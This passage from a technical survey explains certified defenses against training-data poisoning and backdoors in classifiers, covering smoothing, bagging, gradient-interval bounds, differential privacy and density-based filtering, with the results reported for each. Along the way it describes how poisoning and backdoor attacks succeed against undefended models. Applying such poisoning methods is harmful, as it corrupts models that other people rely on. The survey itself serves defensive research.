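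Whether the number of features affects the certificate depends on what limits the attacker. If the limit is a total distance, the formula doesn't contain the number of features. If the attacker may instead change every pixel value by up to *c*, an image with *d* values can move by up to *c*√*d*, so at a given noise level the largest *c* that a certificate can cover shrinks as 1/√*d*. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing each by 16 out of 255 moves the image by 3.5. The same barely visible change moves a color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels by 24.

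Larger images aren't always harder to protect. If someone enlarges a picture by replacing each pixel with four identical ones, a model can average the four and halve the noise. The defender can then double σ, which makes up for the doubled distance. Extra features make protection harder when they add noise without repeating useful information, so the intrinsic dimension of the data (the number of directions in which they vary) may matter more than the number of recorded features.

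*RAB* also tests nearest-neighbor classifiers, which label an input by looking up the most similar training examples. Their vote shares can be calculated exactly, without training many models. On Spambase, a set of 4,601 emails described by 57 features, certified accuracy against the three triggers was between 33% and 42%. On MNIST, with 784 features, it was at most 1.6%, and on CIFAR-10 at most 1.8%. Noise in each extra feature makes it harder to tell which training examples are close. But the emails were also easier to classify without any defense (98.7% accuracy, compared with 83.2% on MNIST and 22.0% on CIFAR-10), so the number of features can explain only part of the gap.

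### Random labels and random pixels

Rosenfeld and co-authors applied smoothing to labels. With two classes, the defender flips each training label with probability *q*, trains a classifier, and repeats this with new random flips. The number of adversarial label flips that a prediction is certified to withstand grows with the winning class's lead in the classifiers' votes.

The protection depends heavily on *q*. At *q* = 0.1, a label the attacker flipped keeps the attacker's value 90% of the time. Even if 10,000 models all agree, the certificate covers only two flipped labels. At *q* = 0.4, a flipped label keeps the attacker's value 60% of the time, and the certificate covers more than 60 flips. As *q* approaches 0.5, each label carries less information and the attacker gains less by changing it.

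Two advantages help explain the method's strong results at separating 1s from 7s. The task is easy, so thousands of nearly random labels can still be enough to tell which group of images is which digit. Rosenfeld and co-authors also used classifiers based on linear regression, for which a formula bounds the vote shares. They didn't have to train an ensemble, so the number of models didn't limit the radius.

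BagFlip, the defense by Zhang and colleagues, combines this kind of noise with bagging. It draws a sample, then randomly replaces some of the pixel values and labels in it. Each sample leaves out most of the poisoned examples, and the noise partly hides the rest. Unlike Gaussian noise, this type of noise also works for data such as words.

BagFlip limits the number of pixels the attacker may change in each image, but not how much each may change. If an attacker makes a faint change to every pixel, BagFlip's certificate is no better than plain bagging's. Rose and Oprea also point out that BagFlip handles labels as if they were extra pixels. A pixel must therefore have as many possible values as there are classes, and pixels and labels must get the same noise. With black-and-white pixels, BagFlip can certify against wrong labels when there are two classes, but not when there are ten.

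### Small samples with Gaussian noise

Rose and Oprea's framework covers all of these methods and allows new combinations. It describes an attacker by four limits:

- the number *m* of training examples that the attacker may replace
- the distance *e* that each of them may move
- whether their labels may change
- the distance that the test input may move.

For the traffic-sign attack, these would be the number of stop signs with a yellow square; the size of the square, measured as a distance between images; a changed label; and the size of the Post-it on the real sign. The attacker can replace examples but can't insert or delete them.

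The defender draws a random sample of *s* examples with replacement, adds noise to their features and possibly their labels, and trains a base model. After training thousands of models this way, the defender adds noise to the test input and takes a vote among the models. Special cases include RAB, in which every model is trained on the whole training set with Gaussian noise, and plain bagging, which adds no noise.

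The proof is the hard part because randomness now enters in several ways, and the standard proof for smoothing requires a separate derivation for each combination. Rose and Oprea instead build on a method for test inputs from *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences* (Dvijotham and co-authors, 2020). An *f*-divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. Here, the two distributions are those of the noisy samples that a base model might see with and without the attack.

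The simplest *f*-divergence is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. A vote by the base model for a given class is one such event, so if the total variation is at most τ, the attack can't change any class's share of the votes by more than τ. As with plain bagging, the prediction is safe if the winning class leads by more than 2τ.

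In their worked example, Rose and Oprea calculate τ for bagging with Gaussian noise. They group the possible samples by *j*, the number of poisoned examples in the sample. Each of the *s* draws hits a poisoned example with probability *m*/*N*, so *j* follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in *s* tosses of a biased coin. A sample with *j* poisoned examples has moved by at most *e*√*j*. For two Gaussian clouds that far apart, the total variation is 2Φ(*e*√*j*/2σ) − 1. Here Φ is the reverse of Φ⁻¹ and turns a number of standard deviations back into a share. Averaging over *j* gives

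τ = Σ P(*j*) · [2Φ(*e*√*j* / 2σ) − 1],

where the sum runs from *j* = 0 to *s* and P(*j*) is the binomial probability. If the attacker can also move the test input by a distance *t*, then √(*e*²*j* + *t*²) replaces *e*√*j*. In that case even a sample without any poison adds to τ, because the trigger alone might fool a clean model.

The noise in RAB must mask a shift of *e*√*m*, while the noise added with bagging must mask only about *e*√(*sm*/*N*), because a sample contains *sm*/*N* poisoned examples on average. With *m* = 260 poisoned images in a set of *N* = 13,007 and samples of *s* = 100, the average is two.

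### Why a limit on each change soon stops helping

The formula for τ shows why limiting each change to 2 hardly helped on MNIST, while limiting it to 1 helped a lot. The table applies the formula to that experiment's settings (samples of 100 images and σ = 0.5), with 1% of the training images poisoned.

| Limit on each change (*e*) | Total variation if the sample contains one poisoned image | τ | Lead needed (2τ) |
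|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 58% |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 96% |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.62 | impossible |
| none | 1 | 0.63 | impossible |

Turning just four pixels from black to white moves an image a distance of 2, which is four standard deviations of the noise. The noisy versions of the original and the poisoned image then hardly overlap, so a base model could distinguish them 95% of the time or more. The proof therefore has to assume that one poisoned image in the sample does almost as much damage as it would under plain bagging.

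Rose and Oprea's own certificates are stronger than the table suggests because they use hockey-stick divergences, a family of measures that treat rare events more precisely than total variation does. If one can calculate them exactly, these divergences give the best certificate that the vote shares allow. This helps most when the vote is nearly unanimous, but it can't restore the overlap that large changes remove.

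Raising σ in step with *e* would restore the overlap, but the base models would then have to train on noisier images. This would lower their accuracy and shrink the winner's lead, cancelling the gain in the certificate. Rose and Oprea conclude that against large changes it is better to add no noise and rely on sampling alone. They also say they don't understand the trade-off between smaller samples and stronger noise well, so better combinations may exist.

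Their proof may also be somewhat loose. It assumes that the observer who compares the clean and poisoned distributions also knows which training examples the defender drew. Base models don't get this information, so they could be more robust than the certificate shows. The same is true of BagFlip, whose certificates the new framework reproduces exactly. The extra information makes no difference if the noisy sample already reveals which examples are in it. That is likely for images at these noise levels, because two different digits usually differ by much more than the noise in any one direction.

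### Results on easy and hard tasks

Bagging with noise showed its clearest gain over RAB in telling handwritten 1s from 7s. Both defenses faced a clean-label backdoor that could move each poisoned training image and the test image by a distance of 1. RAB's certified accuracy was trivial once more than 0.5% of the training images were poisoned, while bagging with noise kept more than 45% certified accuracy at 2%, or 260 images.

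RAB's formula explains its failure. At 0.5% poisoning, the attacker changes 65 images, which gives a total shift of about 8. With 10,000 models and σ = 1, the highest noise level in this comparison, even a unanimous vote covers a shift of only about 3.2, or roughly ten images. To cover 260 images, RAB would need a σ of at least 5.

The 2% is also above plain bagging's 0.69% ceiling for samples of 100. Bagging with noise can exceed this ceiling because each change is small. The ceiling still applies when an attacker can put any image into the training set.

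Rose and Oprea then let the attacker change labels as well as pixels. On the same two digits, they used samples of 30 images, strong pixel noise, and label noise that kept the original label 90% of the time. Some certificates reached 3.5% of the training set, or 455 images, while plain bagging with samples of 30 can't exceed 2.3%. The 3.5% figure is the end of the curve, so it applies to the most robust predictions, not typical ones.

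The combination also beat plain bagging at telling airplanes from birds in CIFAR-10, but not on the full ten-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10. A model can often recognize a noisy image because many pixels carry overlapping information, but it gets only one label per image, so a wrong label does more damage. Plain bagging did better on ten-class CIFAR-10, but its certified accuracy was only 14.7% with 0.05% of the training set (25 images) poisoned.

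The type of noise made little difference. Rose and Oprea tested Gaussian, uniform and Laplace noise (which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian) on MNIST. Uniform noise was competitive only when the limit applied to the sum of the pixel changes, and only below a poisoned fraction of about 1.2%. Laplace noise was slightly better than Gaussian under the same kind of limit, but only at poisoned fractions of 1.5% or more. Without an attack, plain bagging was always more accurate than any version with noise.

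### Removing the noise before training

Much of the problem comes from training on noisy images, so one could try to remove the noise first. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, did this with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noise into realistic pictures. They add Gaussian noise to every training image, remove it with the diffusion model, and train an ordinary classifier on the cleaned images. To get a certificate, they repeat the process many times and take a vote among the resulting classifiers.

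The smoothing proof still applies because it doesn't depend on what happens after the noise is added, and cleaning the images is part of the training procedure that follows. But the proof assumes the diffusion model is fixed, so it doesn't cover an attacker who has poisoned that model's training data.

The researchers trained 10,000 CIFAR-10 classifiers in 1.7 days on one graphics processor, at 15 seconds each. Without an attack, accuracy ranged from 92% down to 58%, depending on the noise level. Even with cleaning, strong noise lowers accuracy because the diffusion model has to fill in details that the noise destroyed.

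In separate tests, they ran known clean-label attacks that altered 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images by a distance of 3.5 to 6.5 each. Bullseye Polytope, an attack on developers who fine-tune a pretrained network, succeeded every time without the defense and 4% of the time with σ = 0.1, while accuracy fell only from 93.5% to 93.3%. Attacks on networks trained from scratch were harder to stop. Witches' Brew succeeded 71% of the time without the defense, 54% at σ = 0.1 and 10% at σ = 0.25, but accuracy at σ = 0.25 was down to 72.3%. The success rate of Sleeper Agent, a backdoor attack, rose from 40.5% to 66.5% at σ = 0.1 before falling to 19.5% at σ = 0.25.

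None of these successes is certified. Moving 500 images by at least 3.5 each shifts the training set by at least 78. Even with σ = 1 and 10,000 unanimous models, the formula covers a total shift of only about 3.2, which is less than the change to a single poisoned image in these tests. Hong and colleagues note that the attacks failed even at sizes where nothing could be certified. They say this could be because current attacks are far from the worst possible ones or because the certificate is loose. The test results are consistent with both explanations.

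### A small change is not a small number of changes

A certificate from DPA or plain bagging limits how many examples the attacker may change, but not how. RAB and diffusion denoising instead limit the total distance, so the attacker may alter every training image as long as the changes together stay within the radius.

In practice this freedom matters little. If an attacker spreads a total shift of 3.2 evenly over all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, each pixel value changes by about 0.07 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Image files normally store whole numbers, so rounding would erase a change that small. But replacing one all-black image with an all-white one is a shift of 55, far outside the certificate, even though it changes only one of the 50,000 examples.

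Which certificate is more useful depends on how the attacker gets access to the training data. A limit on distance makes sense if the developer has trusted originals and worries that someone has retouched them slightly. It doesn't help if strangers can upload their own images, because a new image has no original to stay close to. Rose and Oprea's framework limits both the number and the size of the changes, but it assumes that each poisoned image is a slightly changed version of a clean one. Against uploads, the noise adds no benefit, and the framework gives the same certificate as plain bagging.

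## Can the effect of poison on the training process be bounded directly?

The proofs for voting and smoothing apply to any training algorithm because they don't depend on how the algorithm works. But most neural networks are trained by gradient descent, which changes the model's parameters in many small steps. A developer can calculate how far a few poisoned examples could shift each step and add up the effects. This can certify a single, ordinary model without an ensemble.

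In practice the calculation overestimates the damage, and the errors compound with each training step. So far, researchers have calculated the damage exactly only for linear models with at most a few hundred training examples. Adding noise to each step gives certificates for larger networks, but the developer has to train many models, and the certified amounts of poison are no larger than those from voting.

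### An interval around every parameter

At each step, gradient descent takes a batch of training examples and computes a gradient for each one, which shows how to change every parameter to reduce the error on that example. It then averages the gradients and moves the parameters a little in the resulting direction. Poisoned examples can influence the model only through these averages.

Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, turned this into a certificate. Their method, Abstract Gradient Training, tracks the lowest and highest value that each parameter could have under any allowed attack. Before training, both equal the starting value. For each batch, the method then does three things:

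1. It calculates the lowest and highest gradient that each clean example could have, given the current intervals. This accounts for poison in earlier batches.
2. It replaces *n* of the clean gradients with the worst ones that poisoned examples could produce.
3. It moves the lower end of each interval by the update that lowers it most, and the upper end by the update that raises it most.

If the attacker can insert anything, one example could have an enormous gradient, and no finite interval would be safe. The developer therefore has to clip the gradients during training, so that each value lies between −κ and κ. In a batch of *b* examples, the highest possible average gradient for a parameter is then

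(1/*b*) · (sum of the *b* − *n* largest upper bounds + *n*κ),

and the lowest follows in the same way. If poisoned examples have to stay close to the originals, clipping isn't necessary, and the developer can train as usual.

After training, the method checks every parameter setting within the intervals. It certifies a prediction if the winning class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest possible score. To cover backdoors, the check also allows for changes to the test input.

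The certificate applies to one random seed and one order of the training data, with each poisoned example in the same batch as the one it replaces. The budget *n* limits the number of poisoned examples in each batch, so to certify against *m* poisoned examples however they are spread across batches, a developer has to set *n* = *m* for every batch.

### Four updates by hand

Suppose a model has a single parameter θ and predicts θ for every input. The batch contains five examples with targets 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. The error is half the squared difference between θ and the target *y*, so its gradient is θ − *y*. Training starts at θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.5 and κ = 1, and the attacker can replace one of the five examples.

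Without an attack, the average gradient is −0.5, and θ rises to 0.25. To keep θ low, the attacker removes the 0.8 and inserts an example with a gradient of +1. The gradients then sum to −0.7 and average −0.14, so θ rises only to 0.07. To push θ up, the attacker removes the 0.2 and inserts an example with a gradient of −1, which raises θ to 0.33. The first interval therefore runs from 0.07 to 0.33, and the attacker can reach both ends.

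The second update uses the same five examples. To find the new lower end, the method starts from the lowest θ, 0.07, but uses gradients calculated for the highest θ, 0.33. No real training run could combine the two. The table shows how this mismatch widens the interval.

| Update | θ without an attack | Calculated interval | Range the attacker can really reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.07 to 0.33 | 0.07 to 0.33 |
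| 2 | 0.38 | 0.01 to 0.63 | 0.11 to 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.44 | −0.17 to 0.96 | 0.14 to 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.47 | −0.49 to 1.36 | 0.15 to 0.72 |

The real range stops growing at a width of 0.65 because the clean examples pull θ back whenever it drifts too far. The interval calculation loses this pull, so each update multiplies the interval's width by 1.4 and adds 0.26.

A larger batch dilutes the poison but doesn't stop the compounding. With one poisoned example among 500, the poison adds only about 0.0026 to the width at each update, but the existing width still grows by about half each time, so the total passes 0.6 after 12 updates. Smaller learning rates slow this growth. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues say that useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual.

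The method has another source of error in networks with many parameters, because it picks the *n* most damaging examples separately for each parameter, while a real attacker has to use the same *n* examples for all of them.

### Results for single models

In a test on MNIST digits reduced to 32 features each, where the attacker could flip labels, Abstract Gradient Training beat Rosenfeld's label smoothing only when there were few flips, and it never beat DPA. Its advantage is that training typically took less than twice as long as usual and produced one model, whereas the DPA ensemble had 3,000.

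The method tolerated more poison in a test on retinal scans. The researchers trained a small network to separate healthy from diseased eyes, leaving out scans of one disease, drusen. They then fine-tuned its last layer on batches of 6,000 scans. Half of each batch showed drusen, and the attacker could tamper with these. When the attacker changed only labels, the guaranteed accuracy fell to that of the network before fine-tuning at about 600 wrong labels per batch (10%). When the attacker made only small pixel changes (up to 0.02), it fell to that level at about 500 altered scans per batch.

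These fractions are far above DPA's on CIFAR-10, but the task had only two classes, the attacker could affect only one layer, and the earlier training data had to be clean. The guarantee was also weaker when the attacker could insert arbitrary scans. In the backdoor setting, allowing changes of 0.009 to the test image brought the fine-tuned network's certified accuracy below 50% even without poison.

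The researchers also bounded the error of models that predict numbers. One predicted household electricity use, with up to 100 altered records in batches of 10,000. Another predicted steering angles from road images, with up to 300 slightly wrong labels. The bounds on the electricity model became looser as the network got wider or deeper. The method does worst on tasks with many classes, because its bounds for the usual multi-class training objective are especially loose.

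When the researchers simulated attacks on the electricity model, the parameters stayed close to their clean values and well inside the intervals. The attacks were simple, so the results don't show how much further a better attacker could move the parameters within those intervals.

The later framework, *Abstract Gradient Training*, can replace the interval arithmetic with mixed-integer programming, a kind of optimization that allows yes-or-no variables, to get narrower intervals. *Abstract Gradient Training* also suggests combining these certificates with voting, which would raise DPA's ceiling if the certificates could show that base models' votes stay the same despite some poison. But the slices would have to be small, and interval bounds perform worst on small training sets.

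### Exact answers for very small models

Abstract Gradient Training and DPA are both sound, meaning they never certify a prediction that an allowed attack could change. They are also incomplete, because they can fail to certify a prediction that no allowed attack could change.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) presents the first method for ordinary gradient training that is both. The method writes the whole training run as one optimization problem, with a yes-or-no variable for whether the attacker changes each example and other variables for the new data, the parameters after every update and the final test predictions. A solver looks for the poisoned training set that causes the most errors. Because the whole run is one problem, each gradient has to match the parameters it came from, which removes the mismatch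 in the worked example.

The solver computes both a lower and an upper bound on the worst-case damage. Every poisoned set it finds is a working attack, so the worst case is at least that bad. Simplified versions of the problem give the upper bound. When the two bounds are equal, the answer is exact. If time runs out first, the upper bound is still a valid certificate.

The experiments used models with a single linear layer, trained on data from 80 iris flowers, 320 diabetes patients or 100 artificial points arranged in two crescents. On the crescents, the solver found the exact worst case for up to five flipped labels, or 5% of the training set, but couldn't finish within an hour for six or more. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100 and 1.2 billion ways to choose six.

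Earlier methods with looser bounds certified 0% accuracy in all of these experiments. They failed because their bounds were loose, at least where the exact method certified some accuracy. The researchers attribute the zeros to the small training sets, so the gap between the earlier methods and the exact one could be narrower on larger sets.

On the crescents, flipping a few labels shifted the model's boundary between the classes enough to cause significant errors. On the diabetes data, an attacker who could shift 50 labels by up to 0.5 each made the training error swing up and down instead of settling.

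### From privacy to robustness

Differential privacy requires each possible result of training to be almost equally likely whether or not any one record is included. This protects the people whose records are in the training set, because the result reveals little about any one record. It also limits how much a single poisoned record can affect training.

Training has to be random for this to work. Formally, a training procedure is (ε, δ)-private if, for any two training sets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one example, and any outcome *E*,

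P(*E* | *D*) ≤ e^ε · P(*E* | *D*′) + δ.

A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. The usual method for neural networks, DP-SGD, samples a random batch at each step, clips each example's gradient and adds Gaussian noise to the sum. Unlike noise on the training images, this noise also protects against arbitrary new images, because clipping limits every image's gradient.

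For a poisoning certificate, the outcome *E* can be that the trained model calls a certain photograph a cat. The developer trains many models with fresh noise and uses their most common answer. To cover *m* poisoned examples, one applies the inequality *m* times. Xie, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, state the result as

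P(*E* | *D*) ≤ e^(*m*ε) · P(*E* | *D*′) + δ · (e^(*m*ε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1).

Suppose that 90% of the models call the photograph a dog, that ε is 0.1, and that δ is small enough to ignore. The other labels share the remaining 10% of the votes. One poisoned example could raise their share to 11%, ten could raise it to 27%, and 16 could raise it to 49.5%. With 17, the bound reaches 55% and dog could lose its majority, so the certificate covers 16 examples.

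Because the bound grows exponentially, the certificate grows only slowly as more models agree. If 99% of them predict "dog", it covers 39 examples. At ε = 1 and 90% agreement, it covers only one. Covering 500 images, or 1% of CIFAR-10, at 90% agreement would require an ε of about 0.003, which means adding a lot of noise.

Early certificates based on privacy covered only a model's overall accuracy. *Differentially-Private Decision Trees and Provable Robustness to Data Poisoning* (2023) gives such guarantees for single decision trees and reports that they are stronger than those for logistic regression. Rose and Oprea credit later work by Liu and co-authors with extending the approach to individual predictions.

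### How much private training can certify

The general formula holds for every private procedure, so it doesn't use the specifics of DP-SGD. In *Enhancing the Antidote* (2023), Liu, Cullen and colleagues analyzed DP-SGD's sampling and noise together directly and reported certificates more than twice as large as earlier ones.

However, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, found an error in the proof, which assumes that a group of poisoned examples can shift the sum of the gradients no further than one example can. Ten examples can shift it ten times as far, which weakens the protection as much as dividing the noise by ten. The reported doubling therefore needs to be recalculated before anyone can rely on it.

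Saxena and colleagues derived a corrected version of that bound and a tighter one of their own. Their method separately checks every way of dividing the *m* changes into insertions and deletions. For DP-SGD, no proof that treats the rest of the procedure as a black box can certify more. They tested the method by fine-tuning an 18-layer network, pretrained on ImageNet, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The certificate doesn't cover poison in the ImageNet images.

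The researchers used batches of 128, noise with a standard deviation of three times the clipping limit, and eight passes through the data. They observe that the combined sampling and noise then behave almost like ordinary Gaussian noise, so the smoothing formula applies approximately. On CIFAR-10, it gives a radius of about 21 · Φ⁻¹(*p*_A), where *p*_A is again the winning label's share of the votes. That is about 27 images at 90% agreement and about 50 if 1,000 models all agree. Fifty images are 0.1% of the training set, the same as DPA's ceiling with 100 slices.

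More noise would increase the radius but make learning harder. More training reduces the radius, because poisoned data can affect the model at every update. Doubling the number of passes divides the radius by about 1.4. With the same batch size, noise and number of passes, the certified count grows with the square root of the training set size *N*, so the certified fraction shrinks as *N* grows.

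The same framework can cover triggers, which DPA's proof does not, if the developer also adds noise to the test image and combines the two guarantees. With DPA, ten poisoned examples can affect at most 10 of 100 slices, and the noise on the test image limits how much a trigger can change the votes of the other 90.

### Attackers who react during training

Some models keep learning after release, for example from users' ratings of their answers. An attacker can then watch how the model changes and choose the next poisoned example accordingly. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) cite earlier evidence that such attackers can be significantly more powerful than those who must poison a fixed dataset in advance. Bose and colleagues developed certified bounds on the damage a reacting attacker can do, and used these bounds to design more robust learning algorithms.

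Abstract Gradient Training also covers an attacker who adapts as training proceeds, because it assumes the worst replacement in every batch, whatever values the parameters have reached. But online learning has no last update, so intervals that keep widening eventually become too wide to certify anything. A guarantee that holds indefinitely has to account for the clean data's pull on the parameters. In the worked example, this pull keeps θ between 0 and 0.825 however long training continues, even if the attacker replaces one example in five at every update.

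## What difference does the intrinsic dimension of the data make?

Training data usually vary in far fewer directions than they have features. An attacker can use the unused directions to plant a backdoor without changing what the model does on ordinary inputs, and for some undefended models one poisoned example is enough. But poison in an unused direction lies apart from the clean data, so a filter that looks for isolated examples can often find it. When clean data vary in many directions, this filter works less well, because clean examples are isolated too.

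The guarantees that depend on intrinsic dimension are about filters rather than single predictions. The formulas for certified radii in voting, smoothing and private training don't contain the intrinsic dimension, so it can affect those radii only indirectly, for example by changing how many examples a base model needs.

### Beads on a wire

Three coordinates give the position of a bead on a straight wire stretched across a room, but the bead's distance along the wire determines all three. A dataset of such positions has three features and an intrinsic dimension of one. Bending the wire into a coil changes the coordinates, but one number is still enough to locate each bead. Images also vary in fewer ways than their pixel count allows. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, but the corner pixels are black in every image, and neighboring pixels tend to change together.

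*Defending SVMs Against Poisoning Attacks* (Ding, Yang and Huang, 2020) measures intrinsic dimension by the doubling dimension. This is the smallest number ρ such that, for any distance *r*, at most 2^ρ balls of radius *r* are needed to cover the data within 2*r* of any data point. On the straight wire, the beads within 2*r* of a given bead lie on a stretch of length 4*r*, which two balls of radius *r* can cover, so ρ is 1. On a flat sheet, covering a disk takes seven disks of half its radius, so ρ is about 2.8. So the doubling dimension of a flat surface differs somewhat from its ordinary dimension, but it doesn't depend on how many coordinates describe the surrounding space.

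Applying the definition repeatedly shows that covering data that extend over a distance of 10*r* takes roughly 10^ρ balls of radius *r*. That is 10 balls for ρ = 1, 1,000 for ρ = 3 and ten billion for ρ = 10.

### Why a distance filter worked on digits and failed on reviews

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) gave an early sign that some datasets are much easier to defend than others. The models it defends are support vector machines (SVMs), which separate two classes with as wide a gap as possible. Before training, the defender removes every example that is too far from the center of its class, either in any direction (the "sphere") or along the line between the two class centers (the "slab"). The attacker knows the filter and adds examples that pass it.

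For each dataset, the researchers calculated an approximate upper limit on the damage any such attack could do, and constructed an attack that often came close to this limit. In most of the tests, the filter used the true class centers, which a real filter could not have. The table shows the resulting test errors. Dogfish contains photographs of dogs and fish, and IMDB contains film reviews.

| Dataset | Training examples | Features | Error without poison | Filter knows the true centers | Filter estimates the centers from poisoned data |
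|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1s and 7s | 13,007 | 784 | 1% | at most 4% with 30% poison | 40% with 30% poison |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1% | at most 4% with 30% poison | 22% with 30% poison |
| IMDB | 25,000 | 89,527 | 12% | 23% with 3% poison | not reported |

The 4% figures are the worst results from the attacks that Steinhardt and colleagues tried. The upper limits they calculated were 7% for the digits and 10% for Dogfish. These limits assume that errors on the training and test sets are similar and that the filter doesn't remove important clean data. Calculating them also requires the clean training set, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend using them to compare defenses during design, not to guarantee a deployed model's performance.

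Steinhardt and colleagues attribute the IMDB result to the dataset's high dimension and many irrelevant features. Each feature records a word, and most words have little to do with whether a reviewer liked the film. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 irrelevant features, each varying independently by about 1 around its average. The squared deviations add up to about 10,000, so a typical clean example is about 100 away from the center of its class. The filter has to accept examples at that distance to avoid discarding ordinary ones. An attacker can therefore place a poisoned example 100 away from the center in a single direction, where clean examples vary by only about 1. In that direction, the poisoned example pulls on a linear classifier about 100 times as hard as a typical clean one.

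The number of features alone doesn't explain the difference. Dogfish has more features than training examples, yet it resisted the attacks because its classes were well separated and the filter therefore left little room for harmful examples. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) later proved a version of this for classes with bell-curve distributions. Linear classifiers resist attacks on their overall accuracy if the classes are far apart, vary little, and leave the attacker only a small set of permitted examples. They argue that these properties largely explain why the best attacks do much better on some benchmarks than on others.

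More elaborate filters have failed too. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) got past filters based on nearest neighbors, training error and the main directions of variation in the data. With 3% poisoned data, they raised the error of a spam detector trained on Enron emails from 3% to 24%.

### Looking for isolated examples

A density filter checks whether an example has close neighbors instead of how far it is from a center. This doesn't help in the example with 10,000 independent features, where two typical clean examples are about 141 apart, and a typical clean example is also about 141 from a poisoned one placed 100 from the center in a single direction. If all 10,000 features are instead copies of one another, the clean examples lie on a line. With 1,000 clean examples, a typical one has a neighbor less than 1 away, while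 the poisoned example is about 100 from its nearest neighbor. The two datasets have the same number of features and differ only in intrinsic dimension.

Ding and colleagues analyzed a filter of this kind based on DBSCAN, a standard clustering method. It works separately on the examples of each class:

1. An example is a core point if more than a set number of examples lie within distance *r* of it.
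2. An example that isn't a core point but lies within *r* of one is a border point. All others are outliers.
3. The method links core and border points within *r* of each other into clusters, and the defender trains only on the largest cluster.

They turned to filtering because the obvious alternative is too slow. A defender could instead search for the given number of training examples whose removal leaves the widest gap between the classes. Ding and colleagues proved that even a simplified version of this problem is NP-complete, so an efficient exact method very probably doesn't exist.

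The filter's guarantee depends on a sampling theorem. Suppose the clean examples of a class come from one connected region with doubling dimension ρ and a smooth boundary, and every poisoned example is more than δ from that region. With enough clean examples, every ball of radius δ inside the region probably contains more than the required number of neighbors. All the clean examples then join one cluster, and no poisoned example can link to it. If there is less poison than clean data, the largest cluster is exactly the clean data.

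The number of clean examples has to exceed the larger of two expressions, and the second, leaving out constants and logarithms, is

ρ · λ² · *a*^(2ρ) · (1/ε)^(ρ+2), where *a* = (1 + ε)Δ / ((1 − ε)δ).

Here Δ is the width of the region, λ measures how unevenly the data fill it (1 for an even spread on a flat surface), and ε is an error allowance below 1/8. The number of recorded features doesn't appear in the expression. But if the region is ten times as wide as δ, each additional dimension multiplies the requirement by more than 1,300, and at ρ = 3 the expression exceeds 400 billion. Ding and colleagues say their bound is probably too conservative, partly because it requires a filter that removes every poisoned example.

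The number of poisoned examples doesn't appear either. The theorem connects intrinsic dimension to the tolerable poisoned fraction because a higher dimension requires more clean data, so a fixed number of poisoned examples makes up a smaller fraction. If the clean data are dense enough and the poison is far enough away, the fraction hardly matters.

### How the density filter performed

The filter did better in tests than the theorem suggests. To create artificial data, Ding and colleagues generated two curved surfaces from random polynomials and used their degree as a rough stand-in for intrinsic dimension. Raising the degree from 25 to 65 sharply reduced the accuracy of most defenses, while changing the number of recorded features had less effect. But a higher degree also makes the surfaces more twisted, which could make the classes harder to separate even without poison.

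The researchers added 4% to 10% poison to three real datasets, using two existing attacks that were not designed to get past density clustering. All the defenses lost accuracy as the poisoned fraction rose, but the density filter lost much less than the others. The filter found all the poison in a dataset of letters at every fraction tested, and at least 95% of it in a dataset of satellite images.

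The results on mushroom records were weaker. With the label-flipping attack, the filter's F₁ score, which combines the share of poison found with the share of removals that were correct, rose from 0.72 at 4% poison to 0.86 at 10%. Ding and colleagues tuned the filter to remove as many examples as the attacker had added, so it missed about 28% of the poison at the 4% level and 14% at the 10% level. That left about 1.1% and 1.4% of the training set poisoned. A real defender would have to guess how many examples to remove.

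The theorem doesn't certify a prediction, because the developer can't check its conditions from a suspect training set. If the conditions held, the developer would train on exactly the clean data and every prediction would stay the same, which is a stronger result than a certificate for one prediction. But the conditions depend on the true shape of the clean region and on the poison lying far enough from that region, so the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who makes faint changes to correctly labeled images.

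### Could a lower dimension raise certified radii?

Higher intrinsic dimension could lower the poisoned fraction that voting defenses tolerate by increasing the slice size *s* they need. Suppose a classifier labels each input by its nearest training example and needs at least one example in each small ball that the data occupy. If the data are ten balls wide in each direction, a slice needs about 10 examples in one dimension, 100 in two and 1,000 in three. The ceiling on the tolerable poisoned fraction, 1/(2*s*), falls from 5% to 0.5% to 0.05%. Real classifiers often need far fewer examples because a whole class may occupy one broad region, so these figures are only an illustration. Published tests of voting defenses compare datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, which also differ in many other ways, so they don't isolate the effect of intrinsic dimension.

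*The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) gives a limit for another family of defenses, which replace the average gradient in each training step with a statistic that is less sensitive to outliers. In linear and logistic regression, an attacker can manipulate the defended model arbitrarily once the ratio of poisoned to honest examples reaches 13 divided by the square root of the number of parameters. That ratio is 13% for 10,000 parameters and 1.3% for a million. The result assumes honest data that vary equally in all directions, so the attack doesn't rely on directions the data leave unused.

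### Spare capacity for a backdoor

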